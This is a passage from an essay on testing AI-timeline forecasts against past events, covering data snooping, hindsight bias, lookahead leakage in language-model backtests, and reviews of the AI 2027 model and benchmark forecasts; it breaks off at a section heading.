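It is also hard to say how many variants a modeller has effectively tried, because they are usually similar. They may share an estimate of the brain's speed and differ only in how fast prices are assumed to fall. If the 20 variants in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the chance that at least one would land within two years of the truth would be about 56% instead of 94%, roughly the same as for six independent variants. Counting all 20 as independent therefore exaggerates the role of luck, while counting only the published variant ignores most of it.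 Sullivan and colleagues could see how similar their rules were because they had a century of returns. A hindcaster has to guess, or vary the inputs over plausible ranges and see which variants move together.

According to Bailey and colleagues, published backtests almost never report how many trials were run. For AI models, the count should arguably include variants that other people ran and dropped, but nobody has recorded those.

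Bookkeeping is therefore the useful thing to borrow from finance. A hindcast project can log the date, inputs and result of every variant it runs, including those it abandons halfway. If the log contains 20 variants and the best one's forecast was off by a year, readers can see from the table above that luck might well explain that result.

Sullivan and colleagues also tested a strategy that needs no hindsight. Each day it followed whichever rule had made the most money so far. Over the century it earned 14.9% a year, against 17.2% for the rule that turned out to be best. A hindcast could similarly use, in each year, the variant that had best predicted training compute up to then. The gap between its result and that of the best variant would give a rough estimate of how much hindsight improved the best variant's result.

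### When the modeller ran only one version

A log doesn't help if the modeller ran only one variant but would have run another had AI history gone differently. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described this problem in a 2013 essay, *The garden of forking paths*. They argued that a researcher who performs only one analysis may still have chosen it based on the data, because each choice seemed sensible given the data.

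Someone running a 2016 hindcast today might start from the largest training run, count training compute and leave out the cost of building robots. These choices seem natural because of what happened later. If a clever program running on ordinary computers had reached the milestone first, the same person might just as naturally have started from the best algorithms and ignored training compute. Four choices with two options each make 16 variants. If knowledge of the outcome guided every choice perfectly, and the variants were independent, the only run in the log would have a 90% chance of landing within two years of the truth.

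In medicine and psychology, researchers can guard against this by registering their analysis before they collect the data. A hindcaster already knows the outcome. Writing down the plan first still prevents later adjustments, but it doesn't stop that knowledge from shaping the plan. A partial remedy is to write next to each choice what the modeller would have done if, say, language models had stalled in 2018. If they would have chosen differently, the choice depends on the outcome.

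### Running every defensible combination

A better approach is to list the defensible options for each decision, run every combination and publish all the results. Sara Steegen and colleagues call this a multiverse analysis. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed a similar method, the specification curve, which sorts the results from lowest to highest and marks which options produced each one.

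This is easy to do for the invented 2016 example. The earlier ranges for task length, the price of computation, algorithmic efficiency and spending each give a low, middle and high value. That makes 81 combinations, which the table groups by spending.

| Spending growth per year | Combinations | Earliest and latest arrival | Median arrival | Within two years of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03x | 27 | 2033–2088 | 2052 | 0 |
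| 1.5x | 27 | 2027–2052 | 2038 | 6 |
| 2.2x | 27 | 2025–2040 | 2032 | 7 |
| All | 81 | 2025–2088 | 2037 | 13 |

A modeller who wanted to show that the method pointed to 2030 could choose any of 13 combinations, and four others give dates within two years of 2050. A paper could present any of these as its reasonable central case. If it reports every combination, readers can see that the middle half of the dates fall between 2032 and 2046, and that every combination close to 2030 assumes at least 1.5x growth in spending. They can then argue about whether people in 2016 should have expected that growth.

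The modeller still decides what goes on the list, and two people who know the outcome might draw up quite different lists. Adding a fourth, faster option for spending would make the median date earlier. Counting every combination equally also assumes that flat spending is as likely as rapid growth. The modeller could ask someone who expects slow AI progress to add options, and publish the results with and without them. A wide spread doesn't prove that the method is bad, because the evidence in 2016 may not have been enough to settle the date.

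### Which forecasters people remember

People also select among forecasters. The AI Futures Project praises the brain-based forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg based on a comparison with what their contemporaries would probably have said. Checking that comparison requires knowing what those contemporaries did say.

For the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) examined 65 published forecasts of roughly human-level AI. Only three date from 1971 to 1992. Two were by Moravec and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power to the level of the brain. So there are almost no published forecasts from that period to compare with Moravec's, and Waltz's used the same method.

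The nearest substitute is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser also describes. About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The first group was wrong, and the last group, which put the date after 2022, did better than Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010. However, "more than 50 years" is a much safer answer than a specific date.

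The record also depends on who counts as having used the method. The mathematician I. J. Good reasoned in 1962 that a machine with the intelligence of a small lizard could be scaled up to that of a baby, and then of a baby Newton. He guessed that this would happen by 1978. In 1965 he thought a machine far beyond any human was more likely than not before 2000, and in 1970 he put it at about 1994, give or take ten years. Good used the size of brains to estimate what a machine would need, but he didn't extrapolate a trend in computing power. Including him adds three misses to the record. Excluding him is also reasonable, which makes it easy for someone who already likes the method to leave those misses out.

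Moravec's forecast of 2010 was wrong, and Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028 so far only match current forecasts. Luck could fairly easily produce such a match. If 20 people in 2000 had each picked a year at random between 2010 and 2060, there would be an 81% chance of at least one landing within two years of 2029, and a 48% chance of two or more doing so.

Kurzweil and Legg deserve more credit than people who pick dates at random. They explained their method and kept to their dates for about 25 years, though few experts agreed with them for much of that time. But because they used much the same method, their agreement is closer to one success than two. Kurzweil was too optimistic about hardware and left out training. Both errors make a date too early, so if 2029 turns out to be right, something else in his forecast must have offset them.

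A fuller collection doesn't entirely solve the problem, because its contents can depend on who does the collecting. About 70% of the forecasts that Muehlhauser examined came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people, including Legg, whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who did the original search worked with MIRI, which had close ties to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from the collection.

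Selection can also make forecasters look worse than they were. Most early AI papers predicted no date for human-level AI, and people rarely quote those. As an example of early overconfidence, people often cite a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The article misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald", and Minsky denied saying what it quoted.

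The full sample therefore gives the AI Futures Project's claim only weak support. Two people who extrapolated computing power around 2000 named dates that now look plausible, but an earlier forecast by the same method failed, and there are hardly any other forecasters to compare them with. Better evidence will arrive soon, but a miss would barely count against Legg, who gave only even odds of human-level AI by 2028. It would count more against Kurzweil, whose prediction of 2029 is firmer.

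## Forecasters who already know the outcome: people and language models

Most of the safeguards so far depend on someone judging what would have seemed reasonable in 2010 or 2016. That person knows what happened next, and knowing an outcome tends to make it look more predictable than it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. Researchers in finance and forecasting increasingly use language models as stand-ins for past forecasters, but most of these models have also learned the outcomes.

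### What knowing the answer does to people

The classic experiments appear in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence that said one of the outcomes had occurred. The sentence was false for three of those groups.

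In all 24 comparisons, an outcome seemed more likely to the students who believed it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, but some differences were much larger. Students who didn't know how the war ended gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57%.

Fischhoff then asked 80 other students, who had also read an outcome, to answer as they would have without it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points more likely than people who hadn't known it. In another experiment, students tried to guess what their uninformed peers had answered, and knowing the outcome shifted their guesses by 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the earlier difference of 10.8 points, so trying to ignore the outcome made little difference.

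Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One group of students rated the relevance of each fact on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 4.3 among those who didn't know the result and 5.8 among those who believed the British had won.

Later reviews found a fairly modest effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. An effect of 0.39 means that a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of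 people who don't know it.

Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three attempts. One, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60. The other two, including the preregistered *Hindsight Bias*, failed to replicate the effect. Given the two large reviews, the bias is probably real, but its size may vary between settings.

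Simply warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), though reconstructing how things looked at the time may help. Getting people to think about other ways events could have gone seems more promising. Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues report in *Learning to Consider Alternative Causes* that several researchers have neutralised the bias this way.

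### Choosing 2016 parameters today

In the earlier example, a forecaster in 2016 gave a 25% chance to the fastest of three spending paths. In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average. Doubling the odds here would raise 25% to 40% and move the average arrival date from 2040 to about 2038. If the modeller put similar weights on hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency, and those odds doubled too, the date would move by nearly three years in total.

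Three years is much less than the eight to ten years the modeller could gain by entering one later value. But hindsight may affect AI modellers more than it affected the students in the experiments. Fischhoff found that the less likely an outcome had seemed, the more being told it had happened raised people's estimates of its probability, and the actual growth in AI spending was above the whole 2016 range. The students had also read only one sentence about the outcome, while anyone modelling AI today has spent years reading about it.

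Knowing the outcome changes both what seems relevant and how probable things seem, and the change in relevance is probably harder to deal with. Anyone looking through conference papers from 2016 today will tend to stop at the ones on language models. A lenient hindcast also requires the modeller to guess what other people who didn't know the outcome would have done, and Fischhoff's students did badly at that task.

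It therefore makes sense to use probabilities that people wrote down at the time, such as those in the 2016 expert survey, wherever they exist. Where they don't, the modeller could start by writing out how AI might have advanced mainly through robotics or game playing, and which evidence from 2016 would have pointed that way. This takes little effort, but it would be difficult to check that it worked. Fischhoff could compare his students with others who didn't know the outcome, but it is hard to find people who understand AI and haven't heard of ChatGPT.

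A language model could in principle fill this gap, because its developer decides which text to train it on.

### How the outcome reaches a language model

Researchers often test language models on past events. They give the model a date, ask it to forecast something that happened later, and score the answer. This is quick, but most models have trained on text from after that date.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) shows how strong this memory can be. In July 2020 the American government announced a $765 million loan for Kodak to make drug ingredients, and the company's shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.3 only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date, and asked whether the shares had gone up or down. The model put a probability of about 99.99% on "up".

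They repeated this for many companies and dates. The model often gave a definite answer for dates before December 2023, when its training text ended, and almost never for later ones. They also had it predict share returns from news headlines. Where its recall was one standard deviation stronger, the link between its predictions and actual returns was about 32% stronger. This extra accuracy disappeared after the cutoff.

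Telling a model to ignore what happened later doesn't reliably help. Gao and colleagues cite work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, in which models recalled economic figures even when told to respect a historical boundary. Fischhoff's students also had trouble ignoring outcomes they knew when told to do so.

The choice of questions can leak the answer even if the model remembers nothing. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a 2025 test that includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already been resolved, the answer must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset gave away their answers in this way, and at least 10% in another.

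A hindcast of AI milestones can easily make the mistake of using only questions with known answers. Such a set will contain too many successes, because in 2026 we can know whether AI will perform a task by 2040 only if AI has already performed it. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test, which would limit the hindcast to questions whose deadlines have passed.

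Questions that researchers write after the event are worse, because their details can give away the outcome. Paleka and colleagues describe a dataset based on news reports that asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have asked this unless a body had been found there. They subjectively estimate that over 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way. Similarly, a forecaster in 2016 would learn where to look from an AI question that named the Transformer or asked about the cost of training a chatbot.

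Many forecasting systems also search the web, and search engines don't keep later information out. Pages change after publication, and sidebars show recent headlines next to old articles. Even when every page has the right date, today's search engine ranks the results, and that ranking can reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the city's virology institute appeared prominently.

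*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured how often pages found with Google's date filter contained information from after the cutoff date. For 71% of the 393 questions tested, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41% a page directly revealed the answer. A language model had a Brier score of 0.24 when using documents without leaks, barely better than always saying 50%, and 0.10 when using documents with major leaks. Leaks were more common for cutoff dates in 2021 and 2022 than for more recent ones, presumably because older pages have had more time to change, so they could be even more common in a search limited to 2016.

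Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found a much smaller problem in a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked. Removing every response that an automatic checker flagged raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

The two studies disagree partly because one counts search results that leak and the other counts questions with at least one leaking result. If each result has a 1.65% chance of leaking, independently of the others, a question with 75 results has a 71% chance of at least one leak. The Bridgewater system also concentrated on high-quality news sources. The larger fall in the Brier score comes from comparing clean documents with badly leaking ones, so it shows the effect a bad leak can have rather than the effect of an average search.

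Alur and colleagues also tested their system on questions that nobody could answer yet, which is impossible in a hindcast from 2016. On 64 of these that soon resolved, it scored 0.10, slightly better than market prices, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

Finally, stated training cutoffs are inexact. One version of GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, said there was no public record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. It might have guessed, because in October newspapers were already discussing a visit. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date instead. This helps with events from last year, but not with forecasts from 2016, because a model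 released in 2026 was trained about a decade later.

### Separating leakage from age

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. If the model does better on the earlier events, researchers suspect that it memorised them. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still failed the check because they did better on the earlier questions. A model's knowledge gets stale, so it has an advantage on events closer to its cutoff even without leakage.

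Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this advantage from leakage, however many questions there are, so researchers need some outside reference. They can look for a sudden jump at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorised answers stop abruptly. Or they can check whether the scores of a second model, trained on none of the outcomes, change with the age of the questions in the same way.

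The paper represents a leak as a pull towards the truth:

P = (1 − w)H + wY

Here P is the forecast, H is the forecast the model would have made without the leak, Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and w is the strength of the leak. The leak reduces the squared error from (H − Y)² to (1 − w)²(H − Y)². If H was 30% and the event happened, a leak with w = 0.5 raises the forecast to 65% and cuts the squared error by three quarters, from 0.49 to 0.12.

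The formula also implies that a leak helps most where a forecast made without it would have been badly wrong. In a hindcast of AI progress, these cases would be the surprises, where a good hindcast would also look most impressive. One example is the MATH scores, which superforecasters badly underestimated.

To test the theory, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a language model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes of 988 forecasting questions. Training on one document with the answer improved the Brier score by about 0.01, on sixteen by about 0.04, and on sixty-four by 0.063. With sixty-four documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth, though the formula had predicted a larger gain on the hardest.

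They then examined five models that looked contaminated on the usual check. When compared with a suitable clean model, none showed a significant leak. This result is reassuring for this test, but the test could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10, and sixteen planted documents had an effect of only 0.04. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.5's scores dropped by 0.078 just after its December 2025 cutoff, as they would if it had memorised some earlier answers, but only 60 questions fell before the cutoff.

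These results don't show that language models are safe to use in an AI hindcast. The questions resolved in 2024 or later, often close to the models' cutoffs, when people had written relatively little about the answers. By contrast, the rise of language models since 2016 is one of the most discussed events in any recent model's training text.

### Models trained with and without later data

A more direct way to measure look-ahead bias is to train several versions of a model, each on text up to a different year. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve such models, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each model classified headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares, and the researchers measured how well its labels predicted the next day's return. They ran the same test on two similar families of models, PIT and ChronoGPT.

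The table compares model versions trained only on text from before the headline's year with the 2024 version, which was trained on text from the whole period. Each number is the change in return, in hundredths of a percentage point, for a one-standard-deviation change in the model's answer.

| Model | Earlier text only | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, tuned to follow instructions | 28.3 | 33.0 |
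| DatedGPT, untuned | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| PIT, tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| PIT, untuned | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| ChronoGPT, tuned | 5.8 | 0.0 |

For the best DatedGPT models, later text improved the result by 4.7, or about 17%. Yan and colleagues emphasise a larger number, 26.4, which measures how strongly returns followed the part of the 2024 version's answers that was missing from the earlier versions' answers. The larger number is good evidence that the later text added something, but the 17% is a better guide to how much that text inflated the test result.

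Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, got nearly the opposite result with models that read only numbers. They gave the same history of share returns to versions trained on data up to different years and asked for forecasts. In 18 of 20 comparisons on the American market, versions trained on later American data did worse than the version whose data stopped before the forecast date. Adding a year of data from before the forecast date cut the average error, measured against a simple forecast from past averages, by 0.72 percentage points, while adding the next year raised it by 5.65.

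The most likely explanation is that text names the company and the event, so a language model can connect a headline with later reports about the same thing. A model trained only on returns doesn't have these identifiers. It learns general patterns, and patterns from later years may fit earlier years badly. The result for these models still depends on the training data, since later data from markets around the world slightly improved the typical American forecast.

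DatedGPT's results are easier to reconcile with those of Zhang and Stadie. Yan and colleagues could detect much smaller effects with about 61,000 headlines than Zhang and Stadie could with 1,646 questions. They also compared a decade of forecasts with and without later text. Zhang and Stadie mostly looked for a change around one date, so they could miss a leak that helped equally before and after it.

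This means a leak doesn't necessarily improve a timelines model's score. Chen and colleagues point out that a forecast that used later data breaks the dating rule even if it did badly.

### Three remedies and what they would need

Training only on old text is the cleanest remedy. Yan and colleagues selected web pages by the date a crawler had saved them, which kept later changes to the pages out of the training data. Each round of training took about 2,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, so a university group could afford it.

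But the resulting models aren't very capable. They have 1.3 billion parameters, and the 2016 version scored 24.8% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, about what guessing would give. It may be able to tell good company news from bad, but it couldn't usefully assess evidence about the brain's computation or future AI budgets. Preparing the data can also introduce later knowledge. Yan and colleagues used a recent language model to choose which old documents to turn into training examples, so the selection may reflect later interests.

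A dated model would have to be much better at reasoning, while still using only old text, before it could stand in for a 2016 forecaster. Researchers could test such a model by leaving the 2016 expert survey out of its training data, asking it for dates for the survey's 32 milestones, and checking whether its answers resemble the experts'. If its answers matched what happened much better than the experts' did, that would be a reason to look for a leak of later information.

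Yan and colleagues tested their models on share returns, not on AI progress. In their one AI example, they asked the 2024 version about Claude Code, a programming tool released in 2025, and it made up a wrong answer. This suggests that the cutoff worked, but it isn't evidence that the model could forecast such a tool.

Even with a perfect dated model, a questioner who knows the outcome could bias the forecast through the choice of questions, for example by asking about spending on language models and never mentioning robotics. They could also try many wordings and publish the best answer, which is data snooping. A committee could reduce both problems by fixing the questions in advance, using topics from documents of the period.

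Checking claims one by one works with today's stronger models. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) built a system that splits a model's explanation into claims and looks up when each first became public. It discards claims that are too recent, searches again, and bases the final forecast only on claims that pass this date check.

Leakage here is the share of the reasoning behind a forecast that came from later information, with more weight given to claims that affected the forecast more. With an ordinary date-filtered search, leakage was 13.1% for the model Qwen3.5-35B. Checking reduced leakage to 1.8%, while accuracy, measured as one minus the Brier score, fell only from 85.4% to 83.9%.

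Checking lowered scores more on tasks that depended heavily on later knowledge. In one task, the model had to rank shares by their returns in the six months from December 2019, just before the pandemic. Checking reduced leakage from 73% to 12% and the score from 0.72 to 0.61. Random rankings would average 0.50, so the model may have had some forecasting skill, but some memory of the pandemic may also have survived the checks. The score for predicting Supreme Court decisions, where old cases are more useful, fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

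Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system blocks leaked information but does not remove it from the model's memory. This is a serious weakness for an AI hindcast, because a model whose training data shows that language models prevailed could support a forecast of 2030 using only claims from before 2016, and every claim would pass the system's checks. The system would need to record the claims that the model considered but left out, and preferably let a model trained only on text from before the forecast date choose among them. For now, the system seems more useful for checking a human modeller's register of dates than for writing the forecast.

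Researchers also try to prevent recall by hiding names and dates. Gao and colleagues say this removes some cues but leaves subtler ones, and that models have still recalled figures after researchers hid the identifying details. AI would be especially hard to disguise because its largest projects used 300,000 times more computation after six years. Few other technologies are likely to have had such an increase, so a model could probably recognise the field from that number alone.

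Hiding names also removes information that a forecaster at the time would have had. Someone predicting AI budgets in 2016 needed to know that Google and Facebook were rich and interested in AI. A disguised hindcast would therefore work best for narrow inputs, such as extending an unlabelled cost curve. Researchers would need to test the disguise by mixing the AI curve with similar curves from other industries and asking the model to identify each one. If the model picked out the AI curve more often than chance, the disguise would have failed.

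The same test could work on people, and it would provide something close to Fischhoff's uninformed group. Forecasters could extend unlabelled curves that all stop in 2016, and the modeller could use their answers instead of choosing a growth rate. This would help with prices and perhaps with spending, but not with deciding which field to measure or how much computation the target needs, because those questions make no sense without the labels.

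## What three published tests of AI forecasting models show

Few people have tested AI forecasting models on past events, but three tests are detailed enough to examine closely. One ran the *AI 2027* timelines model backwards, and another compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores. The third is the record of METR's time-horizon trend since its publication in March 2025. The rerun of Davidson's model is a refit, so it isn't included. For each test, this section examines what the people involved already knew, what they chose, what they left out and what happened afterwards.

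### Running the AI 2027 model backwards

The AI Futures Project published its first timelines model in April 2025, alongside *AI 2027*. The model forecasts when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do all the coding its best engineers do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two versions starts from METR's time horizons, which measure AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. In early 2025 the best system could complete tasks that take people 15 minutes with 80% reliability. This version extends that horizon until it reaches the length a forecaster thinks a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

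They gave roughly equal weight to two kinds of growth. In one, the horizon doubles at a steady rate. In the other, which they called superexponential, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The model also assumes that AI tools speed up AI research. With Lifland's middle settings, the speed-up for algorithmic research is 1.1 in early 2025 and 8.5 once a superhuman coder exists. The published code filled in the values between with this formula:

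speed-up = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^(p/60)

Here p is the progress since the start, counted in months at the 2024 pace, and 60 is roughly the number of months needed to reach a superhuman coder. The code then averaged the result with 1 to reflect the assumption that AI would not speed up the growth of computing power.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal ran this calculation in reverse, one day at a time. This is a fair test, because nothing in the formula is specific to 2025. The reversed calculation implied that research in 2022 ran at about 0.6 of the model's reference speed, so it would have sped up by about two thirds to reach that speed. Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

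A speed-up of 1 means AI tools make no difference. The formula's value drops below 1 less than three months into the past and is 0.32 at 36 months back, which would mean AI tools had cut algorithmic research to about a third of its normal speed. Averaging 0.32 with 1 gives 0.66, close to the figure titotal got with Jurkovic's settings.

Lifland replied that this was a coding mistake. He had meant to extrapolate the gain from AI tools, which was 0.1 at the start, and not the total speed:

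speed-up = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^(p/60)

The corrected formula approaches 1 in the past and never drops below it. Halfway to a superhuman coder, it makes algorithmic research 1.87 times as fast, rather than 3.06 times as in the published code. Correcting the mistake also moved the forecast's median date nine months later.

Running the model backwards was useful because people have some idea of how fast research went in 2022. In a forecast for 2027, 3.06 would have been much harder to recognise as a mistake. Jurkovic's 3–30% was also a guess, and later evidence suggests that it may have been too high. The AI Futures Project notes that open-source developers in a METR trial took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, and it has since lowered its own estimate of the speed-up. A lower estimate would make the original backcast look even worse.

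### A better fit and two missing models

titotal also compared the backcast with the time horizons METR had measured for earlier models. With the mistake still in the code, the superexponential curve missed most of the history, while the steady one came fairly close. Once the authors corrected the code, the superexponential curve fitted much better and the steady one badly missed the three earliest models.

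The paper says the good fit was largely luck, because its authors hadn't checked it before publishing. That makes the fit more informative than one they had aimed for. But they found the mistake because a critic showed them a bad fit. Modellers who look for mistakes only when the fit is bad will end up with too many good fits, even if every correction is right.

A graph published with *AI 2027* left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two earliest models in METR's data. When titotal asked why, the authors said that their horizons were too short to be meaningful. titotal found this unconvincing, because the graph included GPT-3.5, whose horizon was eight seconds, but not GPT-3, whose horizon was two seconds, and because the curve fitted worse when the two missing models were added.

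Their later reply gave a better reason for dropping the two models. METR had measured the models from before 2023 on a separate set of very short tasks, which seemed different from the others, and the authors thought GPT-3's horizon at 80% reliability should be about zero. This is reasonable, although they had similar doubts about GPT-3.5 and kept it. Readers of the original graph couldn't tell whether the two models were missing because of poor data or a poor fit. A later version of the graph included both models.

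The curve on the *AI 2027* graph did not come from the model either. It was a simple illustration in which each doubling was meant to take 15% less time than the last, and a separate coding mistake made it rise too fast in 2025. This confused people when new results arrived. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that its horizon at 80% reliability was 25 minutes. Another user replied that this was strong evidence against the *AI 2027* model, because the curve reached four hours by the end of the year.

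The AI Futures Project later calculated that this horizon had grown 0.66 times as fast as on the misdrawn curve, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the real model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The measurements therefore supported the model even though they fell short of the graph. Forecasters who want others to grade a model should publish its actual output for each year.

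### The parts that a backcast could not reach

The model's other version, which its authors preferred, starts from a forecast of when AI will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. A curve they fitted to past scores put this date between early 2026 and early 2027. But the simulation drew its dates from ranges that the forecasters chose themselves. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The simulation then added guesses of how long several further steps would take, such as handling larger and more complex software. These guesses totaled about two years.

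A backcast can't test these guesses, because they describe steps that no AI system has taken yet. The authors replied that the fitted curve had informed their ranges. They later dropped the RE-Bench component and said this was partly because of time pressure.

Another dispute concerned the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

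4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon around the start of 2029, whether it starts from 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. titotal thought this made the curve suspect. The authors answered that if AI systems had much shorter horizons today, the first doubling should also take longer, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on what AI can already do. This is a decent answer, but it makes the model hard to hindcast from 2022, because that would require a doubling time measured by then, and METR published its first one in 2025.

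Corrections from titotal and another critic, along with a few from the authors, moved Lifland's median for the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. In December 2025 the authors replaced the whole model with one that keeps the accelerating curve but makes each doubling only about 8% easier than the last. They rejected a much faster acceleration partly because it backcast poorly. That was a sensible use of the data, but a good backcast is no longer an independent test of the new model.

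### Grading the scenario's predictions for 2025

*AI 2027* includes predictions about 2025 that can already be graded, unlike its date for the superhuman coder. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, but this figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew as predicted. The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figures because it considers computing power less central to the pace of AI progress. This is reasonable, but the choice of method can change the grade by 26 percentage points, so it is better to choose the method before the results arrive.

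OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion that the scenario predicted for the leading company. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The effect of AI on research speed was well behind the prediction, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting point. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid 2029 instead of filling 2027. The group expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which would move the takeoff to between mid 2028 and mid 2030.

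One of the clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real problems in software projects. The scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%.

### Six ways to predict a benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast the same benchmark in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They first tested six methods on past data by fitting each one to older AI models and checking it on newer ones. The test covered 38 models and six benchmarks.

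Each method starts with either a model's release date or the computation used to train it. Some methods predict the benchmark score directly. The others first predict a general measure of ability and then use that to predict the score:

ability = c × date + d

score = σ(e × ability + f)

Here c, d, e and f are numbers fitted to the data, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. One measure of ability, PC-1, summarises a model's results on other benchmarks. The other is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

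The table shows each method's typical error on a scale where a perfect benchmark score is 1, so an error of 0.082 is about eight percentage points.

| Method | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date predicted better than compute in two of the three comparisons, which is mildly discouraging for forecasts based on compute. Release date probably did better partly because it also reflects improvements in algorithms, which the compute figures leave out. Those figures also cover only the initial stage of training.

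As a further safeguard, the paper reports all six errors, not only the lowest. For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, which goes from release date through Elo, because nearly all leading models had public Elo ratings while many lacked the scores needed for PC-1. Choosing a method for this practical reason, rather than for having the lowest error, gave them some protection against data snooping.

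Some later information probably still got into the test. An Elo rating depends on which other models are in the pool, as the paper acknowledges, and the paper's data include only one rating for each model. The rating of a model from 2023 may therefore reflect votes and competing models from 2024. Some of the benchmarks were also newer than the models. MMLU-Pro, for example, dates from 2024, so nobody could have used it to make a forecast in 2023.

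The test may also suffer from survivorship bias, because models had to appear on a public leaderboard and have an Elo rating, which tends to exclude those that few people used. The paper's data list 51 such models, but the test left out 13 whose amount of training data was unknown, including all four from the French company Mistral. The leaderboard covers openly available models, so the test did not include the leading commercial systems that the paper later made forecasts about.

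The biggest limitation is probably the lack of data. Only models that set a new record counted towards the errors in the table, and there were few of these, so the gap between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be noise. Some of the test periods lasted just two months.

### The forecast for January 2026

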